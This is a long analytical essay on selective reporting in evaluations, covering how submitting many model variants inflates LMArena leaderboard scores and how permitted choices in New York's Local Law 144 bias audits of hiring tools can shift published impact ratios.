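Meta then made one model public, and it entered the leaderboard in second place. That model was an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the version whose weights people could download. The score therefore reflected Meta's decisions to pick one variant from many candidates and to show a system that most users would not get. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, considers Arena one of the best leaderboards for language models, but objects that "just reporting the score of the luckiest variant is not meaningful."

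### A live test with identical models

The researchers also entered their own models from the Aya Vision family, made by Cohere, which competes on Arena. They submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

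Chance easily explains the 17-point gap between the identical copies. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two scores for the same model will differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in what voters liked.

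The paper also simulates larger numbers of variants, but its two results are inconsistent. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Both can be correct only if they assume different amounts of variation among a company's variants. Given the expected maximum for each number of tries, a 100-point gain from ten variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a 50-point gain from twenty requires about 27. The live pair, 38 points apart, fits the smaller standard deviation better, although one pair is very little evidence.

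### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the site, disputes most of this. It calls the variance in the simulation arbitrary, and it is right that the result depends heavily on this one assumption. It calculates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

The two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than their tone suggests. On this scale, the standard error of a score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants should therefore score about 14 points too high. The paper's approximation for identical variants gives 18 points. A model with an advantage of 11 to 18 points wins only about 52% of its battles, but that can be enough to pass several rivals in a crowded part of the leaderboard.

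LMArena also points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. This is true, and it counts against any suggestion that the site measures badly. It doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because a company that can enter a model twice and publish only the better score benefits from this noise. With a standard error of 11 points, the better of two identical entries scores about 6 points too high on average. The site's official ranks take the intervals into account, so noise of this size affects them less than it affects the order of the scores.

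The larger disagreement concerns real differences between variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators distinguish these differences from luck and argue that a benchmark should help a company find its best model. In a similar statement reported by The Decoder, they called tuning models to the preferences of millions of people a good thing.

They have a strong point if the company releases the variant that won. The score then describes a model people can use, and its users are better off than if the company had picked at random. But the score is a poor guide to which company builds better models. In another simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a company whose models are weaker on average takes the lead by testing several, while a stronger competitor submits only one. The variant that Arena's voters picked may also have no advantage on tasks they rarely ask about.

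Private testing also benefits providers by giving them some of the conversations. The researchers trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data and found relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the 112% doesn't translate into a gain on the live site. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the contrast with MMLU still suggests that the models learned to score better on this kind of test without becoming more knowledgeable.

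On equal access, LMArena replies that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It says larger laboratories submit more because they develop more models. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least four of the nine were the researchers' own submissions for the study, so the comparison is weak evidence about normal use. Nothing in the evidence shows that LMArena turned anyone away. But letting everyone submit many variants still favours companies that have 27 to enter, especially if smaller laboratories don't know they can.

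### What the policy of April 2026 changed

LMArena first responded with a May 2025 policy that labeled a score "provisional" only if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and removed the label after 2,000 fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). The site, now called Arena, has since dropped the threshold of ten. If any of a model's votes date from before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected "enough" fresh ones (Arena, 2026).

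Companies may still test several private variants, see the results privately, and withdraw a variant partway through, but nobody can stop a public model's test once it begins. A private test can finish after 1,000 votes. At that point the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average, so the preliminary label is useful.

Fresh votes are a good remedy for luck, even if readers never learn how many variants there were, because the new voters had no part in selecting the model. How quickly the luck disappears depends on whether Arena discards the earlier votes, which it doesn't state in its policy. Discarding them removes the luck immediately, while pooling 3,000 earlier votes with 2,000 fresh ones leaves about 60% of the lucky margin.

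Arena has also dealt with part of the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score at launch, before the public can use the model elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. It has not promised to publish how many variants the company tried.

### How far language-model benchmarks agree

Language models perform more consistently from one test to the next than forecasting models do, so the forecasting results are less alarming for them. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for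 pairs from different categories.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses the same regularity to reduce testing. It runs a new model on a few benchmarks and predicts the remaining scores from correlations in earlier models' scores. A reader could try something similar to fill the gaps in a company's results, but the predictions would be too high if the company had reported only its best scores.

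High correlation limits selection because a large part of each score is the same everywhere. Suppose model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is

$$x_{ij}=g_i+s_{ij}$$

where *g* is a general ability that counts on every benchmark and *s* is a strength or weakness peculiar to one. If scores on each benchmark have a variance of 1, the correlation ρ between benchmarks equals the share of that variance that comes from *g*. As with correlated errors between tries, selection can only exploit the part that is not shared, here *s*. When a company compares its model with a rival, the part of the lead that varies from benchmark to benchmark has a standard deviation of √(2(1−ρ)), and showing the best four of ten benchmarks adds 0.89 times this amount, by the earlier calculation.

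If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the gain would be 1.26 standard deviations. The table shows the gain for higher correlations and the share of randomly chosen pairs in which the model with less general ability could be expected to appear ahead.

| Correlation between benchmarks | Gain from showing the best four of ten (standard deviations) | Pairs in which the weaker model would appear ahead |
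|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 63% |
| 0.73 | 0.65 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 16% |

This rough calculation assumes normally distributed abilities and treats Epoch AI's rank correlation as an ordinary one. Still, a correlation of 0.73 cuts the gain roughly in half, so selection can have a substantial effect.

The choice of benchmarks can probably change rankings among close competitors more than the median correlation implies. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years tend to correlate strongly, because almost any test will place a 2025 model above one from 2019. Benchmarks that cover only recent models may disagree more. Some pairs of benchmarks in its analysis had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are imprecise.

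*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found the same pattern when it replaced full benchmarks with small subsets of their questions. About a third of comparisons between similarly sized models involved differences too small for the subsets to preserve reliably, compared with 6.9% of comparisons between small models (about 7 billion parameters) and large ones (about 70 billion).

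Experiments that change the mix of questions find moderate effects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared test sets that mixed subjects in different proportions. A typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points across the English sets and by 5.0 across the Korean ones. The models' ranking largely held, but some neighbouring models swapped places, and in some cases a buyer would have chosen a different model.

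*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) used scores that developers had published themselves, covering 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. Entering existing benchmarks several times, with no new measurements, shifted an equal-weight ranking by about two places per model on average. Two places out of 354 is a small change, but it could decide which model comes first.

They also ranked models using ten well-known benchmarks, then using all the eligible scores, and checked how well each ranking matched the order of models on held-out benchmarks. For models with at least three of the ten scores, the average correlation was 0.80 using the ten benchmarks and 0.84 using all the scores, so the ten had already captured most of the order. But developers had published only about 10% of the possible scores in the collection, and published scores can't show how the models did on the rest.

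## New York's Local Law 144: how permitted choices move the impact ratio

AI companies mostly decide how to test their own models. In New York, a public rule sets out which choices an employer and its auditor may make, so anyone can work out how much each choice could change the impact ratio.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers and employment agencies to get an annual audit of any "automated employment decision tool" they use for hiring or promotion. The vendor that built the tool has no duty under the law. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

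DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (April 2023) requires the audit to give rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven race and ethnicity categories, and for the fourteen combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary with these figures, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose race or sex is unknown, the date of the audit, the date it began using the tool, and the source and an explanation of the data.

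Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. One of the rule's sample tables gives an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, for an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Under Local Law 144, an employer could post that table and keep using the tool.

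### Whether a tool counts as covered

The law applies to software that produces a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The 2023 rule defines the second condition as the employer relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose a recruiter weighs a tool's score against a résumé and an interview, and never lets the score overrule the other two. Local Law 144 covers the tool if the score gets 34% of the weight and the others get 33% each, but not if all three are weighted equally. Outsiders can't see these weights, and many recruiters probably couldn't state them. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of 16 auditors and other experts, points out that two employers could buy the same model from the same vendor and reach different conclusions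 about whether the law applies.

The law also covers only tools for which a computer identified at least some of the inputs and their weights, so a formula whose weights a manager set by hand is exempt, even if the manager meant to discriminate. Tools that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply are exempt too, because the people they assess haven't applied for a specific job.

Some limit on which software the law covers is reasonable, since almost any software used in recruitment assists somebody. DCWP kept the "substantially assist" test as that limit. According to *Auditing Work*, vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil society groups wanted the test dropped because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt.

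An employer that expects a bad ratio may gain most from treating its tool as outside the law, because it then has no ratio to publish. For some time the employer also ran little risk of a challenge. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The risk may now be rising. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP and to inventory their automated hiring tools.

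### Historical data or test data

An audit must use historical data unless there is too little for a "statistically significant bias audit." That phrase has no settled meaning. Statistical significance describes a difference between groups, so even a huge dataset might show no significant difference if the tool treats everyone alike. DCWP has set no standard and leaves the judgment to the auditor.

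An auditor could defend very different thresholds for how much historical data is enough. Detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40% in a single comparison of two groups takes about 770 applicants, by the sample-size formula discussed earlier. In the rule's culture-fit example, 168 applicants count as enough, though some groups have as few as four people.

If the auditor finds the historical data insufficient, the employer may rely on test data. The rule needs a provision like this because a new tool has no records. But DCWP has set no requirements for test data, to leave room for "flexibility and development of best practices". The employer only has to publish an explanation of why the audit didn't use historical data and how the test data was obtained or generated. Whoever assembles the data has a lot of control over the ratio, as in the earlier example of a vendor that added 50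 women with the right certificate.

An employer with three years of adequate records may not use test data. However, DCWP treats data as insufficient if it lacks information on race and sex, and it forbids auditors to infer either. An employer that has screened thousands of people without asking their race or sex can therefore rely on test data. Some employers have an innocent reason for not asking. One auditor in *Auditing Work* described clients who didn't collect the information "because it's sensitive" and then wrongly concluded that their tools couldn't be biased.

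Other auditors in the same study said that some audits still inferred race and sex from names, despite the ban. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split. If the client assigned the labels at random, men and women would have the same expected selection rate no matter how biased the tool was.

### The time window and the region

Employers can also limit historical data to a period or a region. DCWP says only that the audit "should explain why". In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, auditors described windows of one, two, three or more years as reasonable, depending on the number of applicants. They also thought a company could justify including only jobs in New York.

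Choosing between windows after seeing the results has a modest effect, because the windows overlap. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply each year and the true impact ratio is 0.8. A single year's ratio then has a standard error of about 0.13, as in the earlier example. An employer that calculates the ratio for the past year and the past two years, then reports the higher one, would gain about 0.28 standard errors on average and report roughly 0.84. Larger employers would gain less, because their ratios vary less from year to year. If the tool or the applicants have really changed, though, the choice of window can matter much more.

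Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, recommend allowing only records from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. Both work at Eticas, a firm that sells bias audits. Their proposal would remove most of this freedom to choose records and make audits easier to compare. Small employers would have smaller samples and would depend more on test data or on other employers' records.

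### Pooling several employers' records

Pooling means combining several employers' records of the same tool into one audit. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own historical data or has never used the tool. In the example below, one employer contributes a tenth of the applicants.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
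| One employer | 100 of 200 (0.50) | 60 of 200 (0.30) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 900 of 1,800 (0.50) | 864 of 1,800 (0.48) | 0.96 |
| Pool | 1,000 of 2,000 (0.50) | 924 of 2,000 (0.46) | 0.92 |

The 0.92 ratio correctly describes how the tool's customers use it on average, but it is a poor guide to an applicant's chances at the first employer. With these selection rates, the pooled ratio would stay above 0.8 until that employer supplied about 44% of the applicants. The rule sets no minimum for the share an employer must supply. The auditors writing for IAPP thought almost any percentage would satisfy it, even if the pool didn't resemble the employer's own applicants.

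Employers in a pool also don't have to be hiring for the same type of job, which can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose one employer advances 60% of every group and has 900 white and 100 Black applicants. Another advances 20% of every group and has 100 white and 900 Black applicants. Each has a ratio of 1. In the pool, 560 of 1,000 white applicants and 240 of 1,000 Black applicants advance, so the ratio is 0.43. Other mixtures can hide a disparity that exists at every employer in the pool.

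Pooling makes sense for small employers, which may have too few applicants for a useful audit of their own and should pay less for a shared one. It also makes sense for new users of a tool, which have no records. But the rule gives the same option to employers with plenty of data. In one example, an employer with three years of adequate records may choose between an audit of its own data and a pooled one. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, said in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it received 368,536 applications in its 2022 fiscal year. An employer of that size has little need for other employers' records to get a precise ratio.

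### Leaving out applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor leaves them out of the calculations, and the employer publishes how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate the uncertainty this creates. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *u* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

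$$\frac{s}{n+u}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+u}{n+u}$$

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that they all advanced. In one of the rule's sample tables, 170 of 390 Black applicants advance, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and 250 people are of unknown race or sex. If white applicants' rate is held fixed, the ratio for Black applicants could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27. These extremes are very unlikely, since they put all 250 people in one group, but the published 0.84 is less certain than it looks.

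Auditors writing for IAPP found that many organizations were more likely to hold demographic data for applicants who reached an interview or got the job. Leaving out applicants without this data therefore pushes the impact ratio towards 1, even if rejected applicants in every group are equally likely to lack it.

The employer with a ratio of 0.60 rejected 100 white and 140 Black applicants. If half of each rejected group is missing from the data, the audit will show 100 of 150 white applicants and 60 of 130 Black applicants advancing, for a ratio of 0.69. If four in five are missing, it will show 100 of 120 and 60 of 88, for a ratio of 0.82. The employer may only have waited until the interview to ask about race, perhaps to protect applicants' privacy. It has not removed anyone from the data by hand.

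### Small groups and the comparison group

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must then publish the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate.

Leaving out a small group can change everyone else's ratio. Suppose a group with 1.5% of applicants has the highest selection rate, 0.60. A group with a rate of 0.42 then has an impact ratio of 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. If the auditor leaves out the small group and the next-highest rate is 0.50, that ratio rises to 0.42/0.50, or 0.84.

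The rule doesn't clearly permit this second step. It lets the auditor exclude a small group from the impact ratio calculations, but it defines the ratio relative to "the most selected category" and doesn't specify whether an excluded group can still be that category. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that apparently chose its comparison group only from groups above 2%. The summary must include the excluded group's rate, so a careful reader can recalculate the ratios, which isn't possible for most of the other choices.

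There is a sound statistical reason for leaving such groups out, which is that a few people's outcomes can substantially change a small group's rate. The group in this example has 30 of the dataset's 2,000 people, and 18 of them advanced. If only 15 had advanced, its rate would have been 0.50, and the other group's ratio would have been 0.84 without any exclusion. In the rule's own sample table for a résumé-screening tool, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to Native American women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants. Seven of them advanced, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more would have raised it to 0.90.

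Comparing every group with the highest one also makes tools look worse than they are when groups are small. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of advancing, whatever their group, and an audit includes 100 applicants in each of the fourteen combined groups. By the best-of-N arithmetic, the highest of the fourteen rates will be about 0.585 on average and the lowest about 0.415, so the lowest impact ratio will be around 0.71.

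An auditor in *Auditing Work* objected to this method for a related reason. Analysts used to choose which groups to compare before looking at the data, but under the rule the data determine the comparison group. The auditor was right that this undermines ordinary significance tests. The auditor's claim that it also makes cherry-picking easier is less convincing, because when the rule is followed strictly, the comparison group is always the one that makes the other groups' ratios lowest.

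Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the 2% threshold because it removes people from the table who may be especially vulnerable to bias. According to their census figures for New York, if a tool's applicants matched the city's population, six of the fourteen combined groups would fall below 2%: the men and women who are Native American or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or of two or more races. Abolishing the threshold would put these groups back in the table, but their ratios would often mostly reflect chance. A longer data window or a larger pool would help only if it brought in enough of these applicants.

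### Counting scores above the median

For tools that only score applicants, the rule defines a group's *scoring rate* as the share of its members who score above the sample median. The auditor can calculate this without knowing any employer's cut-off, which helps when the tool is new or when the audit pools employers with different cut-offs. But an employer that interviews one applicant in ten uses a cut-off higher than the median.

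Take two groups of equal size whose scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. At the median, 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the lower-scoring group pass, so the impact ratio is 0.85. The same scores give different ratios at other cut-offs:

| Share of all applicants who advance | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
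|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 25% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

With scores like these, the required figure understates the disparity at any employer that advances fewer than half of its applicants and overstates it at one that uses the tool only to reject the lowest-scoring tenth.

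The impact ratio can be misleading when scores cluster at two levels. The auditing firm Holistic AI warned about such distributions in a comment on the proposed rule. Suppose that half of the men score 90 and half score 10, while half of the women score 60 and half score 40. Half of each group scores above the overall median, so the impact ratio is 1. But an employer with a cut-off of 70 would advance half of the men and none of the women.

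Here the rule itself prescribes the unhelpful measure, so neither the employer nor the auditor has to choose it. Auditors may add other calculations because the rule sets only a minimum, but they are not required to report the impact ratio at the cut-off an employer actually uses.

Auditors have more discretion over tools that sort people into several tiers. The auditors writing for IAPP were unsure whether to keep the tiers separate, merge them into two, or convert them into scores. Suppose a tool places 30% of men in the top tier and 40% in the middle, and 20% of women in the top tier and 48% in the middle. The women's impact ratio is 0.67 if only the top tier counts as selected and 0.97 if the top two tiers do. Either could be right, depending on which tiers the employer invites to interview.

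### Which choices belong to whom

The employer judges for itself whether the law applies, decides whether and when to ask applicants about race and sex, and chooses between its own data and data pooled from several employers. It also sets the cut-off score for real applicants, which the audit of a scoring tool may not reflect.

The vendor often controls data the auditor needs. It may hold the scores while the employer holds the race and sex data, so the auditor needs both. The vendor is also usually best placed to assemble a pool, and it may commission an audit of its own tool for customers to use, although employers remain responsible for compliance. Since the law doesn't require vendors to cooperate, some are reluctant to. *Auditing Work* reports that one auditor described vendor cooperation as among the biggest obstacles for clients trying to comply.

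The auditor decides whether there is enough historical data, whether to exclude small groups and how to handle unusual outputs. Someone must also decide how to count a person who applied for dozens of jobs at the same company. Counting every application may skew the data, but removing the repeats by hand may look like cherry-picking, according to the article for IAPP.

The rule bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or helped develop or use the tool. Auditors do not need a license or approval. *Auditing Work* found that, despite the ban on employees, some employers conducted early audits in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

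Even an independent auditor depends on others for the data. One auditor in the study said that some clients were "frugal" with data at first and gave full access only after the initial results suggested a problem. By this account, clients sometimes change the dataset after seeing a result, which makes the final ratio hard to interpret even if the added data improve the audit. Another auditor said that the guidance hardly covered sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor said they would never do so.

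An employer only has to post its most recent audit, and the rule doesn't require it to publish trial calculations. The employer in the pooling example could calculate its own ratio of 0.60, join the vendor's pool and post 0.92. It would have to disclose that the data came from several employers, but not that it had first calculated 0.60.

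## What the published New York audits show

Employers that comply with Local Law 144 post their audit results, so outsiders can see some of the choices they made. Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. They count each combination of tool and job position as a separate audit, so one report can contain several.

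A team of six knew of no public list of audits kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Employers and auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The team began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had preserved it properly, and they had to leave it out.

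Researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applicants. But much of this software may not be covered by the law, so the gap is weak evidence of how many companies broke it.

### Where the data came from

Of the 44 reports, 33 (75%) used historical data and seven (16%) used test data. For the other four (9%), the researchers couldn't tell.

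Some of the test data had no apparent connection to how the tool treats people. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a Python function that returns random numbers, so every group had the same expected scoring rate regardless of how the tool treats real applicants. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. These cases are few, but they show that the rule requires little of test data.

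Because employers may pool their historical data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues also found "silent duplicates", their term for identical results that appear in different places without explanation. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying analyses. For example, figures for men and women in Pfizer's 2023 report matched those in a Burlington report on tools for hiring interns and new graduates. DCI Consulting Group had conducted every audit with duplicates, and all but one of these audits described tools from the vendor HireVue.

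Pooling is the most likely explanation, and it would be legal, but someone applying to Burlington would have no way to know that the figures might also describe Pfizer's applicants. At least one Burlington report did give results for two ways of dividing HireVue's three tiers into "selected" and "not selected", which removes one of the choices that could otherwise change the ratio.

The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024, although the law requires an audit every year. In almost all of the 13 pairs, both reports used the same auditor and the same type of data. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse the previous audit's period, some used newer records, and some combined new and old records.

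An employer that reuses a period already knows roughly what the ratio will be. Employers may also change the period because they want current data. The reports don't show whether anyone compared several periods before choosing one. They also often lack a version number for the tool, so a change in the ratio could come from different records, applicants or software.

In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, although the rule requires employers to publish it. In 62%, they couldn't identify the job, which the rule doesn't require employers to disclose. Some tables contained selection rates that didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Rounding could explain some of these errors but not all.

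### How many ratios were unfavourable

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the published audits, or about 61, had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that employers post an audit only if every ratio passes.

Counting the breakdowns by sex, by race and by the two combined separately lowers the share with a ratio below 0.8 to 23%. None of the breakdowns by sex alone had a ratio that low. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which group did worst or which group it was compared with.

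Chance probably explains part of this. A breakdown by sex compares only two groups, usually large ones. As calculated earlier, even a tool that treats everyone alike can easily produce a ratio below 0.8 when there are fourteen combined groups, so one low ratio among them is weak evidence of discrimination.

In an earlier study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) examined 13 different reports from 2023 and found that nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. This finding is closer to that of Gerchick and colleagues than the lower rate suggests, because it is a share of ratios rather than of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would have at least one that did. The two samples also differ, as the later one is larger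 and covers another year.

In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the rule divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits came from DCI's work on HireVue tools for the same four employers, and DCI's reports described a method of combining data that sometimes produced this result. Another was the audit mentioned earlier that apparently chose its comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

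The other ratios in such a table are too high, as in the earlier example of an excluded small group. If all the ratios share one comparison group, a reader can correct them by dividing each by the largest. For example, ratios of 1.20, 1.00 and 0.90 become 1.00, 0.83 and 0.75, which moves the third group from above four-fifths to below it.

The sample is also concentrated in a few employers. If most of the roughly 63 audits with a ratio above 1 came from four employers, those four supplied more than a quarter of all 116 audits. Percentages of audits may therefore be quite different from percentages of employers.

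For two of the tools, a high selection rate is bad for a group. HackerRank's plagiarism detector, for example, "selects" people by flagging them. If it flagged 10% of one group and 5% of another, the second group would have a ratio of 0.5 despite being treated better. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of ratios.

### What the missing applicants could change

In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known.

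Gerchick and colleagues applied the bound described earlier, which first assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to the group in question. Suppose that a tool selected 45 of 100 known applicants from one group, that the comparison group's rate was 0.50, and that another 50 applicants were of unknown group. The published impact ratio would be 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. If the tool rejected all 50, the ratio is

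$$\frac{45/150}{0.50}=\frac{0.30}{0.50}=0.60$$

and if it selected all 50, the ratio is

$$\frac{95/150}{0.50}\approx\frac{0.633}{0.50}\approx 1.27$$

A less extreme case could also change the result. If 13 of the 50 unknown applicants belonged to this group and the tool rejected all 13, the group's ratio would fall just below 0.8. With 150 unknown applicants instead of 50, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.56, and a reader would learn very little from the published 0.90.

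Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. This limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group the ratio is for. The researchers don't think this is realistic, since the same applicants can't belong to every group at once. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

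In the example, if the group made up a fifth of known applicants, it would also make up ten of the 50 unknown ones. Its ratio could then range from 0.82 to 1.00. The 28% is still close to a worst case, because the lower limits are calculated as if the tool rejected all of a group's missing applicants. Both percentages should also include published ratios that were already below 0.8. Neither is an estimate of how many tools have a true ratio below 0.8.

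As shown earlier, the published ratio tends to be too close to 1 if most of the unknown applicants were rejected. The audits generally don't show how many of them advanced, so a reader can't check whether most were rejected.

Some companies drew broad conclusions from incomplete audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version apparently left out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed in any respect. That could mean the auditor's standards were lenient, that its clients' tools were good, or that clients with failing tools kept the results private.

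### Employers that posted nothing

To study the law from a job seeker's position, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking for the audit report and the notice telling applicants that an automated tool will assess them. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

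The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Still, the people searching were trained to recognize the documents, and many found the search frustrating.

It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues warn against this, and use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which nobody outside can tell. They give seven possible explanations for finding nothing:

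- The employer uses no automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool isn't covered.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit but is keeping it private to reduce its legal risk.
- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

The first is lawful, the third may be, and the fifth is a breach if the employer is still using a covered tool. Emailing the notice is allowed, but it wouldn't explain a missing audit report.

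The researchers then worked with Consumer Reports to contact employers and check for audits they had missed. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them and two supplied audits. The other said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. That employer published no audit because it had changed its hiring in response to the law, a change the law's supporters would arguably welcome.

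There is also some direct evidence that employers withheld results. One employer took down its audit before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions. Stronger evidence comes from interviews in which several audit firms said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Auditors also said that, in their experience, many, and perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8.

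These accounts fit the theory that readers can't tell employers with bad results from employers with no results. But nobody knows how many audits employers commissioned, so nobody can work out what share they withheld or how much worse the unpublished ratios are.

An employer with a poor ratio has a financial motive for withholding it. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Their example doesn't support this very well, since iTutorGroup settled a federal age-discrimination case for less than that, $365,000. But an employer that expected no enforcement in New York would have treated the fine as close to zero.

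Lawsuits are a more visible threat. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a case that a Black job seeker brought against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. He says that employers using the software turned him down for more than 100 positions. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff in such a case.

### Inside the audits, and behind them

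In one of the 16 interviews in *Auditing Work*, an auditor compared clients' reactions to a bad first result with the stages of grief, beginning with denial: "we must have given you the wrong data or something like that".

Sometimes the client will be right that its data contains errors, since hiring records are messy. But a client that doubts its data only after a bad result will correct only the errors that hurt it. The published ratio can then be too favourable even if every correction was honest.

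Some of the people interviewed sold "pre-audit" services, which help a company organize its data and prepare for the official audit. This can improve the audit, and one auditor said that working closely with clients on their data was necessary to do the job well. It could also let the company learn its likely result before the official audit. Two other interviewees worried that the auditor's financial interest in the work might compromise its independence.

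The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often. The researchers sent 42 invitations, some firms with published audits declined, and all the interviews took place in the law's first six months. People who agree to discuss an audit law may also have stronger opinions about it than those who decline.

Because no outsider holds the full records behind the published audits, researchers can't recalculate an employer's ratio with a different period or pool, the way others did with forecasting datasets. They can show that the rule permits a distorting choice and that a report leaves out the information needed to detect it, but this doesn't show that an employer made the choice because of its result.

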